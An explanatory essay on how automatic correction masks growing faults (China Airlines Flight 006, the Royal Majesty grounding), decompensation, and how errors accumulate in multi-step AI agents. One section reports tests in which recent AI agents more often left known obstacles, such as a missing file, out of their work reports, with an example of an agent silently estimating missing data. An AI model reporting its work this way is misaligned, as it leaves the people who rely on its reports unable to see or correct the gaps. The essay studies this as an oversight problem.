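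Further experiments measured people's willingness to take risks afterwards. The Dillon and Tinsley supplement shows that in one of them, both groups received the same failure data and only one received an extra paragraph about near misses. People in that group tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choice is therefore hard to justify as Bayesian learning that failure was less likely than they had thought, an explanation Dillon and Tinsley considered.

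Near misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and across levels of expertise.

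People seem to interpret a near miss more cautiously when it shows visible signs of harm. In an experiment on hurricanes, Dillon and Tinsley (2015, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*) told some participants about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard of no near miss, or of one with an obvious bad side. They felt more optimistic in general, but were no fonder of risk than the others.

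These are mostly choices about imagined events, and real behaviour may differ. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes Dow and Cutter's study of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state after people had evacuated and Hurricane Fran threatened it later the same season. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, and the needless first evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about the second. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal as a Psychological Trait* reports that people also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses, and it used a ten-item questionnaire to predict responses to a disaster scenario. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that people recognise near misses more often when leaders stress safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the project seems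 important.

### What airlines learn from near misses

Airlines have strong reasons to learn from near misses, and they keep detailed records of them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed data from 64 US airlines for 1990–2007, according to Newswise. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that the airlines learned only from types of near miss that they already recognised and that had caused accidents before. They tended not to learn from new types, which might have taught them the most.

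Near misses can be hard to interpret even with good data. Georgetown University researchers describe one month of ground-radar-style surveillance at four US airports, none of which had a taxiway collision between aircraft in that time. At Memphis, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision five times in 16,433 interactions. At New York's John F. Kennedy airport, this happened eight times in 148,883 interactions, less than a fifth of Memphis's rate. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its pilots and controllers may have been better at working safely at close quarters. The researchers raise the same question about Atlanta. If skill explains the difference, near misses and collisions do not rise and fall together, and the calculation used for the shop's refunds would give the wrong answer here.

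Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, but that doesn't mean most near misses lead to disaster. Madsen, quoted by Newswise, says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, and very few of these errors lead to an accident. An airline could not ground its fleet after every such error, but it can ask what prevented the harm and whether the same protection will be there next time.

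On 5 March 2000, the crew of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to Burbank, California. Similar approaches had ended safely before, but the runway was relatively short for a Boeing 737, so the crew had little margin for error. The aircraft ran through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that the same landing on a longer runway would probably not have ended in an accident.

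## How automatic correction hides a growing fault

The crew at Burbank could see that they were coming in fast and steep. When a machine compensates for a growing fault, supervisors have less evidence of it because the instruments they normally watch keep showing ordinary readings. Hiding a fault by compensating for it is called masking. The compensation is usually worth having, but it can offset a fault only up to a limit.

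### A controller with a limit

The cruise control in the earlier example lost a little speed on every steeper slope. Many controllers remove even that small clue by using integral control, which keeps adding effort as long as any error remains. A simple model shows how such a controller responds to a growing fault.

The error x is the gap between the controlled variable and its setpoint, u is the corrective effort, and d is the disturbance. A dash after a letter means its rate of change per minute.

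x' = −ax + bu + d

u' = −kx

In the first equation, the error shrinks by itself at a rate a, much as a warm cup cools towards room temperature. The controller's effort also pushes it by bu, and the disturbance pushes it by d. The second equation describes the controller, which builds up effort against the error at a rate k. When the error is zero, the effort stays at its current level rather than returning to zero.

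Now let the disturbance grow steadily from nothing, so that d = rt after t minutes. The error wobbles at first and then settles. For it to stay settled, the effort has to grow just fast enough to cancel the growth of the disturbance, which means that bu' = −r. But u' is also −kx. Putting the two together gives bkx = r, and so

settled error = r/(bk)

The settled error depends on how fast the disturbance is growing, not on how large it has become, because the time t no longer appears in the expression for it.

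Suppose a = 1, b = 1, k = 2 and r = 0.1, and the effort cannot exceed 1. The error settles at 0.05. Setting x' to zero in the first equation gives the size of the effort as 0.1t − 0.05, which reaches the limit at minute 10.5. After that, the effort stays at 1 while the disturbance keeps growing, so the error grows too.

| Minute | Disturbance | Effort | Margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
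| 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10.5 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 15.5 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 |

Someone who watches only the error sees the same reading at minute 5, when more than half the margin is left, and at minute 10, when almost none is. If the disturbance stopped growing at minute 10, the error would fall to zero even though the controller was still working near the limit of its range.

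A more responsive controller makes the fault harder to notice. Raising k from 2 to 20 cuts the settled error to 0.005, which few people would notice on a dial, but the controller still reaches its maximum effort at about minute 10. That limit depends mostly on the strength of the machinery, which raising k does not change.

The controller still delays the failure. Without it, the error would reach 0.45 at about minute 5.5, ten minutes earlier, but a supervisor who doesn't know that there is a fault cannot use the extra time. An alarm set to go off at an error of 0.1 would leave a little under four minutes before the error reached 0.45, with or without the controller. When the alarm went off, however, the disturbance would be about 1.17 with the controller, more than six times the value of about 0.18 without it.

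Taking over from the controller carries another danger. If someone switches it off at minute 10, its correction stops at once, and the error climbs from 0.05 to 0.45 in about half a minute. Whoever takes over has to supply nearly the full correction immediately, and can't tell from the error reading how much is needed.

In the model, the controller measures the error correctly. When a real controller does not, as on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground in 1995, even the corrective effort does not reveal the fault.

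### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985 a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours after leaving Taipei for Los Angeles. The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), includes flight recorder data that let readers compare the autopilot's corrections with their results almost second by second.

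The aircraft ran into light turbulence. Its automatic speed control reduced power on all four engines and then, at about 10:11:10, increased it again. Three engines responded, but the outermost engine on the right wing stayed near idle. About a minute and a half later it flamed out, meaning its fuel stopped burning. With more thrust on the left than the right, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right.

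Pilots normally counter this mainly with the rudder, which the autopilot on this aircraft did not use. The autopilot could counter it only by turning the control wheel, which moves surfaces on the wings, to the left by at most 22.9°.

| Time | Wheel (to the left) | Autopilot's margin | Roll angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | 0° | 22.9° | level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 15.9° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° | about 3° | 3° left |
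| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | 0° | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | 0° | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | almost none | 23° right |

For two and a half minutes the control wheel kept turning further while the wings stayed within about 3.5° of level. They tilted slightly to the left, although the aircraft would eventually roll right. When the engine flamed out, the autopilot could still turn the wheel about 16° further, and it used all of that in roughly a minute.

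The autopilot's correction also made the problem worse. Holding the wings against the uneven thrust made the aircraft slip sideways through the air, which increased drag and slowed it down. At lower speed, the same movement of the wing surfaces produces less force, so the autopilot had to turn the control wheel even further. The simple model has no such feedback loop, which may be one reason the aircraft went out of control much more abruptly than the error grows in the model's table.

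At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot so that he could push the nose down faster and regain speed. He seems not to have known that the aircraft had already rolled 64° to the right. Within three or four seconds the wheel was back at the centre, which removed the correction to the left while the thrust was still uneven. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dropped more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds.

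During the dive the aircraft entered cloud, and the crew could not make sense of their instruments. The captain and first officer thought the attitude displays, which show the aircraft's tilt relative to the horizon, had failed. The NTSB found no sign of this and concluded that both men had become disoriented. At one point the recorder registered the wheel turned 59° to the right, which would have made the roll worse. The captain regained control after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. When reliable altitude data resumed at 10:17:13, the aircraft was at 9,577 feet and climbing. Forces of up to about five times gravity had torn off large parts of the horizontal tail. The crew landed at San Francisco, and only two people were seriously injured.

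### What the crew could see

The crew could see several signs of trouble. The engine gauges showed that the fourth engine was not responding, and the whole crew knew it. The airspeed fell from about 255 knots to 221, and the first officer told the captain. The control wheel turned in front of both pilots.

According to the NTSB, the wheel and the airspeed were the only things in the cockpit that would have revealed the worsening control problem in the early minutes. The attitude display showed the wings level or nearly so. The heading had drifted by about 4° in almost three minutes, too slowly for anyone to notice easily. The captain did not regularly scan the wheel's position, but he would have felt the wheel move if his hands had been on it.

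Masking explains the captain's behaviour only up to about 10:13:58, when the wings passed through level. For the next 52 seconds, the attitude display right beside the airspeed indicator showed a steepening roll to the right, but he did not notice it until he disconnected the autopilot. The accident therefore needed two failures in sequence: the autopilot concealed a roll problem, and then the captain missed a visible roll because his attention had narrowed to the falling airspeed, the other symptom of the same fault.

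The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident was the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the instruments properly. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The investigators considered whether fatigue had impaired the captain, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but did not find that it had.

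The crew could probably have prevented the accident. The same engine had lost power on two flights in the preceding days, and both times the crew descended, restarted it and continued. Boeing's training manual told pilots that if an engine failed with the autopilot engaged, they should use the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot, keeping a firm hold of the controls. This procedure uses the wheel's position to show how much correction is being applied. It also adds correction that the autopilot could not. When the autopilot reached its limit, the crew could still have used the rudder, which nobody had touched.

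The NTSB's statement that the crew had "more than enough time" is more debatable. The NTSB was counting the time between the loss of thrust and the loss of control, which was more than three minutes. A crew that did not look at the control wheel had much less time, because the roll looked normal until the last minute. The NTSB also thought the captain would probably have been more alert to the uneven thrust if he had been flying by hand. That is plausible, but flying by hand would also have taken attention he needed for the engine.

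### The fuel leak and the two first officers

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) argues that such accidents happen because automation gives people too little feedback about what it is doing. People in high-risk industries often complained of "overautomation", the idea that machines had taken over too much, but Norman argues that automation itself is not at fault.

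Alongside Flight 006, he discusses an incident that a crew reported voluntarily to NASA in 1987. Their three-engined airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The second officer, who looked after the fuel, noticed that the level in tank 3 was dropping, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. He didn't know why, and he told the captain, who sent him back to the cabin to look at the wing through a window.

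While the second officer was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. He told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft began to roll. One wing was lighter than the other, and the autopilot had been holding the aircraft level. The second officer came back and reported fuel streaming from the wing. By then, the two sides were about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

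The difference from Flight 006 was a single remark about a fuel gauge, an instrument that the autopilot did not affect. The remark made the captain look around the cockpit. Until then, neither pilot had noticed the wheel turning in front of them.

Norman compares two imaginary flights to isolate the cause. In one, the captain hands control to the autopilot, and in the other, to a first officer who flies by hand. If an engine loses power or a tank leaks, the autopilot compensates silently, while the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Since the captain is equally removed from the controls in both flights, Norman concludes that what matters is whether the captain is told about the corrections.

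A third case supports him because the failure involved a lack of feedback but no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, killing the captain. The first officer had pointed out that they were too low and got no answer. He did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, because the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever answered.

The same case weakens the second thought experiment, however. Norman assumes that a human colleague will speak up, but on Cape Cod one colleague could not answer and the other hesitated to take over. Norman himself cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Commenting on every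 extra correction takes a well-trained first officer and a crew that talks easily. The fair comparison is between automation with poor feedback and a crew whose members may or may not give good feedback.

Norman and the NTSB agree on most of the facts of Flight 006 but disagree about whether a turned wheel counts as adequate notice. If it does, the captain failed to monitor; otherwise, the cockpit's designers left him badly informed. One way to decide is to check whether other competent people also miss the wheel, and the limited evidence suggests they do. Both pilots missed it during the fuel leak until the second officer's remark. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of that incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the original report.

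One re-enactment proves little, and the two incidents are not a fair sample, because a crew that notices a turned wheel early and trims the aircraft has no accident to investigate and little reason to write to NASA. Still, if someone who has read about this fault overlooks it anyway, that is fairly strong evidence that the cue is weak. "Lack of feedback" is a slightly misleading name for Norman's complaint, since he acknowledges that the information was there but nothing drew anyone's attention to it.

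His explanation is that designers leave feedback out because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps the wings level has finished when the wings stay level. Only the person who may have to take over needs to know how hard the device is working, and on a normal day even that person seems to have no use for the information.

Norman thought it would be easy to program a warning for any particular case, such as a wheel that turns further than usual. It would be harder to warn of the next fault, which would occur in a different system and which nobody had anticipated. He also did not want a machine that nagged. Displays that show how hard the automation is working and how much margin remains are a partial answer. He concluded that the automation of the 1980s was not powerful enough, rather than too powerful, because it could take over the work but could not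 discuss it.

None of this was an argument for going back to manual flight. Norman acknowledges that accident rates had fallen as automation spread, and that most people credited automation. Engines, training and air traffic control were changing in the same years, so the correlation does not show how much of the improvement was due to automation. But it does rule out any simple claim that automation had made flying more dangerous. Silent compensation can cause a few accidents of a new kind while preventing more of the old kinds.

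### Decompensation

Decompensation is the sudden failure that occurs when a system can no longer compensate for a growing disturbance. In medicine, for example, when a patient is bleeding internally, the heart beats faster and the blood vessels tighten, so blood pressure can stay near normal for some time before it collapses. A nurse who also takes the pulse has a better chance of catching the bleeding, because a fast pulse is a sign that the body is compensating.

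Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, extend the idea from bodies and machines to organisations. They describe decompensation as the exhaustion of a system's capacity to adapt as challenges cascade, and list it as one of three basic patterns of failure. The other two are people in different roles unintentionally working against one another, and an organisation relying too long on methods that used to succeed. Their examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management.

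In firefighting the corrective effort is the number of crews at work, and the margin is the number still in reserve. A fire can appear to be under control while the commander sends in one crew after another to keep it that way. The commander who waits until the last crew is busy before calling for help has waited too long, because help takes time to arrive. A rough rule for any growing disturbance is

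margin needed when you act = growth rate × time your response takes

If a fire requires another crew every five minutes and reinforcements take twenty minutes to arrive, the commander has to call for them while four crews are still in reserve. The fire will look under control then, and the call may seem excessive to anyone who judges by the flames.

The same rule applies to the control model, where the disturbance grows by 0.1 a minute. A supervisor who needs three minutes to find and fix the cause must start by minute 7.5, when the margin is still 0.3. The error at that time is about 0.05, as it has been for several minutes and will be for three more. No alarm based on the size of the error can therefore alert this supervisor in time to keep the controller from reaching its limit.

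In the model, the failure looks sudden because the observer's reading goes from no change to steady change, but the fault itself has not sped up. After minute 10.5, the error soon grows by about 0.1 a minute, the same rate at which the disturbance had been growing all along. On Flight 006 the collapse really was fast, partly because the falling airspeed made the autopilot's remaining effort less effective.

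Operators often make the change more abrupt by taking over at the worst moment, which Woods and Sarter call a bumpy transfer of control. A crew remains unaware of a problem such as ice on one wing until the automation is near its limit. They then take over without knowing how much correction the aircraft needs, and it lurches. Operators sometimes have to turn off the automatic correction, but this is safer after someone has found out what it was doing.

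The concept has a weakness as a tool for prediction. After a collapse, the claim that the capacity to adapt had run out is nearly true by definition. The concept becomes useful when someone can measure that capacity beforehand, in degrees of wheel or crews in reserve. But an organisation's capacity often depends on things that are harder to count, such as how tired people are or how well they know one another's jobs.

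### How skilled operators hide design flaws

People compensate for machines, just as machines compensate for people. When people do it well, it is the designers who see only smooth operation. David Woods calls the general principle the law of fluency. Well-adapted work goes so smoothly that it hides how hard the demands were and which dilemmas people had to balance to meet them.

Woods and Sarter found many examples of airline pilots adapting to poorly designed automation, using surveys, simulator studies, incident reports and conversations with instructors and training managers. Some airlines had policies against using certain features of the automation. Pilots passed on warnings about functions that could "burn you", and instructors taught fixed recipes for situations in which the system behaved confusingly. One training manager thought the most important thing to learn was when to switch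 the automation off. Woods and Sarter conclude that poor design causes so few bad outcomes because the people who use it are skilled and adaptable.

The designers they heard from drew a different lesson from the same record, and tended to say that a system had performed as designed, or that it was logical and some users just did not understand it. This was reasonable from their position, because thousands of flights had gone well, and in the few that had not, a pilot had usually done something that looked like a mistake.

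A flaw can easily disappear from the record when pilots usually recover from it. If a confusing feature sets up a dangerous situation on one flight in 100, and pilots recover 99% of the time, the airline sees one serious incident in 10,000 flights and may conclude that the feature is very safe. If the airline then shortens the training course and pilots recover only 95% of the time, serious incidents become five times as common, at one in 2,000 flights. Because the feature hasn't changed, investigators will probably look at the pilots.

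Woods and Sarter describe strong economic pressure on airlines to cut training, and a common belief that spending more on automation allows a company to spend less on expertise. Companies tend to use better teaching methods to reach the old standard in less time instead of a higher standard in the same time. If expertise has been keeping the flaws harmless, cutting training removes that compensation and leaves the flaws in place.

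The law of fluency is difficult to test from results alone, because a good design and a bad design run by skilled operators can both produce a clean record. But people work differently in the two cases. A well-designed system should have few private warnings, home-made checklists or features that people are told not to use, and a designer can find out how many there are by sitting in on a training course.

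### Obstacles that an AI agent does not mention

Unlike an autopilot of the 1980s, an AI agent can describe its own difficulties, since it normally ends a job with a written report. However, the report may not mention them.

In November 2026, OpenAI released two models that people use as agents, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the accompanying safety document, which describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".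 Since the obstacles were known, the models had this information when they wrote their reports.

Suppose a company asks an agent to add up a year's expenses, but the file for March is missing. The agent estimates March from February and April and delivers a complete-looking total. The estimate may be sensible and even close. But the manager can't tell this total from one based on twelve real files, and next year two files may be missing. The estimate corresponds to the turned wheel, and the total to the level wings.

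The comparison is limited because Flight 006 involved a physical disturbance that grew until automatic correction could no longer offset it, whereas a missing file may never get worse. OpenAI's result also comes from tests, and "more often" means more often than an earlier model, so the result does not measure how often users will encounter the problem.

Norman hoped that more intelligent automation would keep people informed the way a good first officer does. These models can describe an obstacle in plain English, but in the two tests they did so less often than the model before them, so the ability to give feedback evidently doesn't guarantee that people get it. Asking for feedback seems to help, since instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

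## How errors build up without an outside check

An agent that estimates one month's expenses without saying so has made one error, and the damage may end there. But if next year's budget starts from a yearly total that includes the estimate, and the following year's budget starts from that budget, the error spreads through work that looks complete. This is a silent error, one that triggers no alarm, failed check or visible malfunction. Silent errors can accumulate until someone compares the work with an independent reference, a source of information that does not share the work's errors.

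Errors can build up in three ways. First, small errors can add up. Second, each step of a job can carry a small chance of ruining the whole job, so longer jobs are less likely to succeed. Third, one error can put a system in a situation it was not prepared for, where it makes more errors. Errors grow at different speeds in these three cases, and stopping them takes different corrections.

### Errors that add

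A clock that loses two seconds a day is a minute slow after a month and twelve minutes slow after a year. The total error is the daily error times the number of days, as long as the daily error keeps the same size and direction. If the clock gained or lost two seconds at random each day, most of the errors would cancel out. After 100 days it would typically be wrong by about 20 seconds (2 × √100) instead of 200.

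If a clock drifts by about a minute a month, resetting it monthly by a time signal keeps the error to about a minute, however many years it runs. The signal has to be independent of the clock. Setting the kitchen clock by the hall clock doesn't correct the error if the hall clock was set by the kitchen clock.

### Errors that multiply the chance of failure

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the job, the chance of completing t steps is

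P(success) = p^t

At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a job can be before the chance of success falls to some level s:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps before the chance falls to 50% |
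|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,930 |

Sinha and colleagues point out that this arithmetic, which people usually cite as a reason for pessimism about AI agents, is also a reason for optimism. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes jobs ten times as long feasible.

Like the calculations for the shop's refunds, the formula assumes that p is constant, that failures are independent, and that nothing repairs an error. Independence matters because failures can fall on the same jobs. If one job in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 go perfectly, the average reliability per step is still 99%, but 99% of jobs finish cleanly however many steps there are.

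Repairing errors matters just as much. If a reviewer catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%. Voting can reduce errors even further. If each step is attempted three times independently, each attempt is right 99% of the time, and the majority answer is used, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error then rises to 97%.

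*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a language model on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The puzzle takes over a million moves, so a model that got 99.99% of them right would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. The researchers had the model produce at least three answers for each move and chose among them by vote, and the system finished with no errors.

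Voting removes only the errors that the voters do not share. If all the copies of a model misread an instruction in the same way, they will vote for the same wrong answer. A few moves in the million-step run needed notably more rounds of voting than the rest, which could be a cause for concern, according to the paper. On a different task, Sinha and colleagues found that pooling several outputs did not match the gains from using a larger model.

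### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Suppose engineers train a program to drive on recordings of a skilled driver. Nearly all the recordings show the car in the middle of its lane, and the program copies the driver well there. Then a small steering error takes the car towards the verge. The recordings include few examples of this, so the program is more likely to make another error, which takes the car further from the situations it was trained on.

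*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much harm errors can do when a program imitates an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. The program's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the excess would be at most Tε.

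*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation of the expected number of errors. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the program is completely lost from then on, all T − t + 1 remaining steps count as errors. Multiplying this number by the chance of a first error at step t, then adding the results for every possible t, gives roughly T²ε/2 while Tε is small, and never more than T. The table shows the result for an error rate of one in 1,000.

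| Steps | Each error costs one step | Each error costs five steps | The program never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 70.5 |

Doubling the length of the job doubles the expected cost in the first two cases and nearly quadruples it in the last.

The T²ε bound describes the worst case, in which ε is measured in the expert's situations and nothing limits how badly the program behaves elsewhere. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if engineers measure ε in the situations the program itself gets into, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a wide road u is small, because the expert soon steers back into the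 lane, but on a cliff edge it can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

The training method DAgger lets the program act while an expert records the right action for each situation. The engineers add these records to the training data, retrain the program and repeat. This teaches the program to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

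Quadratic growth can be avoided even without such corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed plain imitation with a different training objective, the logarithmic loss. They limit the chance that the program departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of the chance at each step, and the gap between the program's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to T. This requires that the program can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same rules at every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds, but ε can shrink as the demonstrations get longer.

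Something similar can happen to language models, which read their own earlier output as they work. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were affected too.

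Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. This kind of accumulation may therefore already be uncommon in the reasoning models used as agents, but other kinds remain. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of extra text made models lose count far more than it harmed their work on each step. A supervisor who spot-checked single steps would mostly find them correct.

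### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces how a small additive error put it on a shoal the following night. (Miles here are nautical miles, and a knot is one nautical mile an hour.)

At 12:52, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver, which ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, came loose at the connector. The satellite signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:12. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known one using its heading and speed. It chirped for one second, showed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room behind the main console, and kept sending out positions. It could have triggered a louder external alarm,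 but the installer had never connected one.

Dead reckoning of this kind leaves out the sideways push of wind and current. A wind of about 16 knots was blowing almost directly across the ship's course. At 22:25 on 10 June, about 33.5 hours after the cable first came loose, the ship ran aground east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was.

drift rate = 17 miles / 33.5 hours ≈ 0.5 knots

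The NTSB estimated that the wind could have created a current of 0.32 knots, which would account for nearly 11 of the 17 miles. Wind pressing on the ship's tall sides would have added to the drift. At the ship's average speed of about 19 knots, drifting sideways at half a knot has the same effect as steering a degree and a half off course, which nobody on board would feel. The accident injured no one, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

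### Checks that shared a source

The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate from the ship's gyrocompass and speed log, compared it with the position from the GPS receiver, and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. But once the receiver had lost the satellites, it was estimating its position from the same gyrocompass and speed log.

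receiver's estimate = true position + drift error

autopilot's estimate = true position + drift error

The difference between the two was practically zero, and would have stayed there if the ship had drifted for a week.

The comparison also checked only the movement since the previous comparison because, by the NTSB's description, the autopilot restarted its own estimate from the receiver's position whenever the two positions agreed. Half a knot is about 15 metres a minute, so a slow drift could have passed every comparison even if the receiver's error had had a different cause. The alarm was good at catching sudden jumps, and on earlier voyages it had usually sounded when poor reception made the position jump about.

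The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that mark. The autopilot's designers expected a receiver without satellites to send blank positions or none at all, while the receiver's designers expected other equipment to check the mark. The industry standard for marine electronics had no explicit way to signal that a satellite receiver was using dead reckoning, so each company had handled this case differently.

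The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plotting could reveal a copying mistake but not an error in the GPS position. When the master compared the chart with the electronic map, the two matched because both used the same GPS coordinates.

The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, an independent reference that finds its position from radio stations on land. An hourly fix from it would have revealed the error long before the ship reached the shoal, since near the US coast the two systems normally agreed to within about 500 metres. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart, with the Loran-C position to the south-east. This is hard to believe, because if the error had grown at a steady half a knot,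 the gap would have been about 14 miles by then, with the Loran-C position to the west-south-west. Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

Another reference was independent but happened to agree with the wrong position. The chief officer was expecting to pass a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. A target appeared on the radar at the time, bearing and distance he expected, but glare on the water kept him from seeing the buoy itself. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck 15 miles to the west-south-west of the first. The ship had by then drifted about 15 miles in almost exactly that direction, so the second buoy appeared on the radar where he expected the first. An observation can check a position only if it would have looked different had the position been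 wrong.

The depth alarm would have been a better test, since the water over the shoals was much shallower than in the shipping lanes. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero. The NTSB thought the normal setting might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning. Lookouts also reported lights and discoloured water that did not fit the plotted position, but the second officer took no action.

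One record on the bridge showed that something was wrong. An automatic logger printed the ship's speed from the GPS data every four hours. After the signal disappeared, it printed 12.7 knots every time, although the officers' records showed speeds of about 19 knots on average and 14 on the second day. It kept printing 12.7 knots while the ship was stuck on the shoal and until the ship reached Boston. A ship's speed varies with wind, waves and engine settings, so a reading that never changes suggests that the instrument has stopped measuring. The ship's actual speed was changing, unlike the controlled variable in the earlier examples of masking, which really was steady.

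The more causes of error two sources share, the less useful one is as a check on the other. Suppose two instruments are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together about once in 10,000 readings. If a tenth of each instrument's errors come from a shared cause, both are wrong about 11 times in 10,000. If all their errors are shared, as with the two dead-reckoning estimates, both are wrong 100 times in 10,000, and the second instrument increases confidence without catching any errors.

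### Twenty edits to a document

Someone who gives a document to an AI agent often has no outside check like Loran-C. If an agent reorganises a ledger of several hundred entries and changes one amount by mistake, the result can still look correct, and finding the error may take as long as reorganising the ledger by hand.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found a way to detect such errors without an answer key. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs every edit with one that reverses it. For example, a model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so the original serves as an independent reference. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits.

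Researchers tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A program written for each field scored how much of the original content survived. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

After 20 edits, the best three models had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Results varied widely by field. Seventeen models handled Python code without significant loss, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while stronger ones mostly altered it, which is probably harder for a reader to notice.

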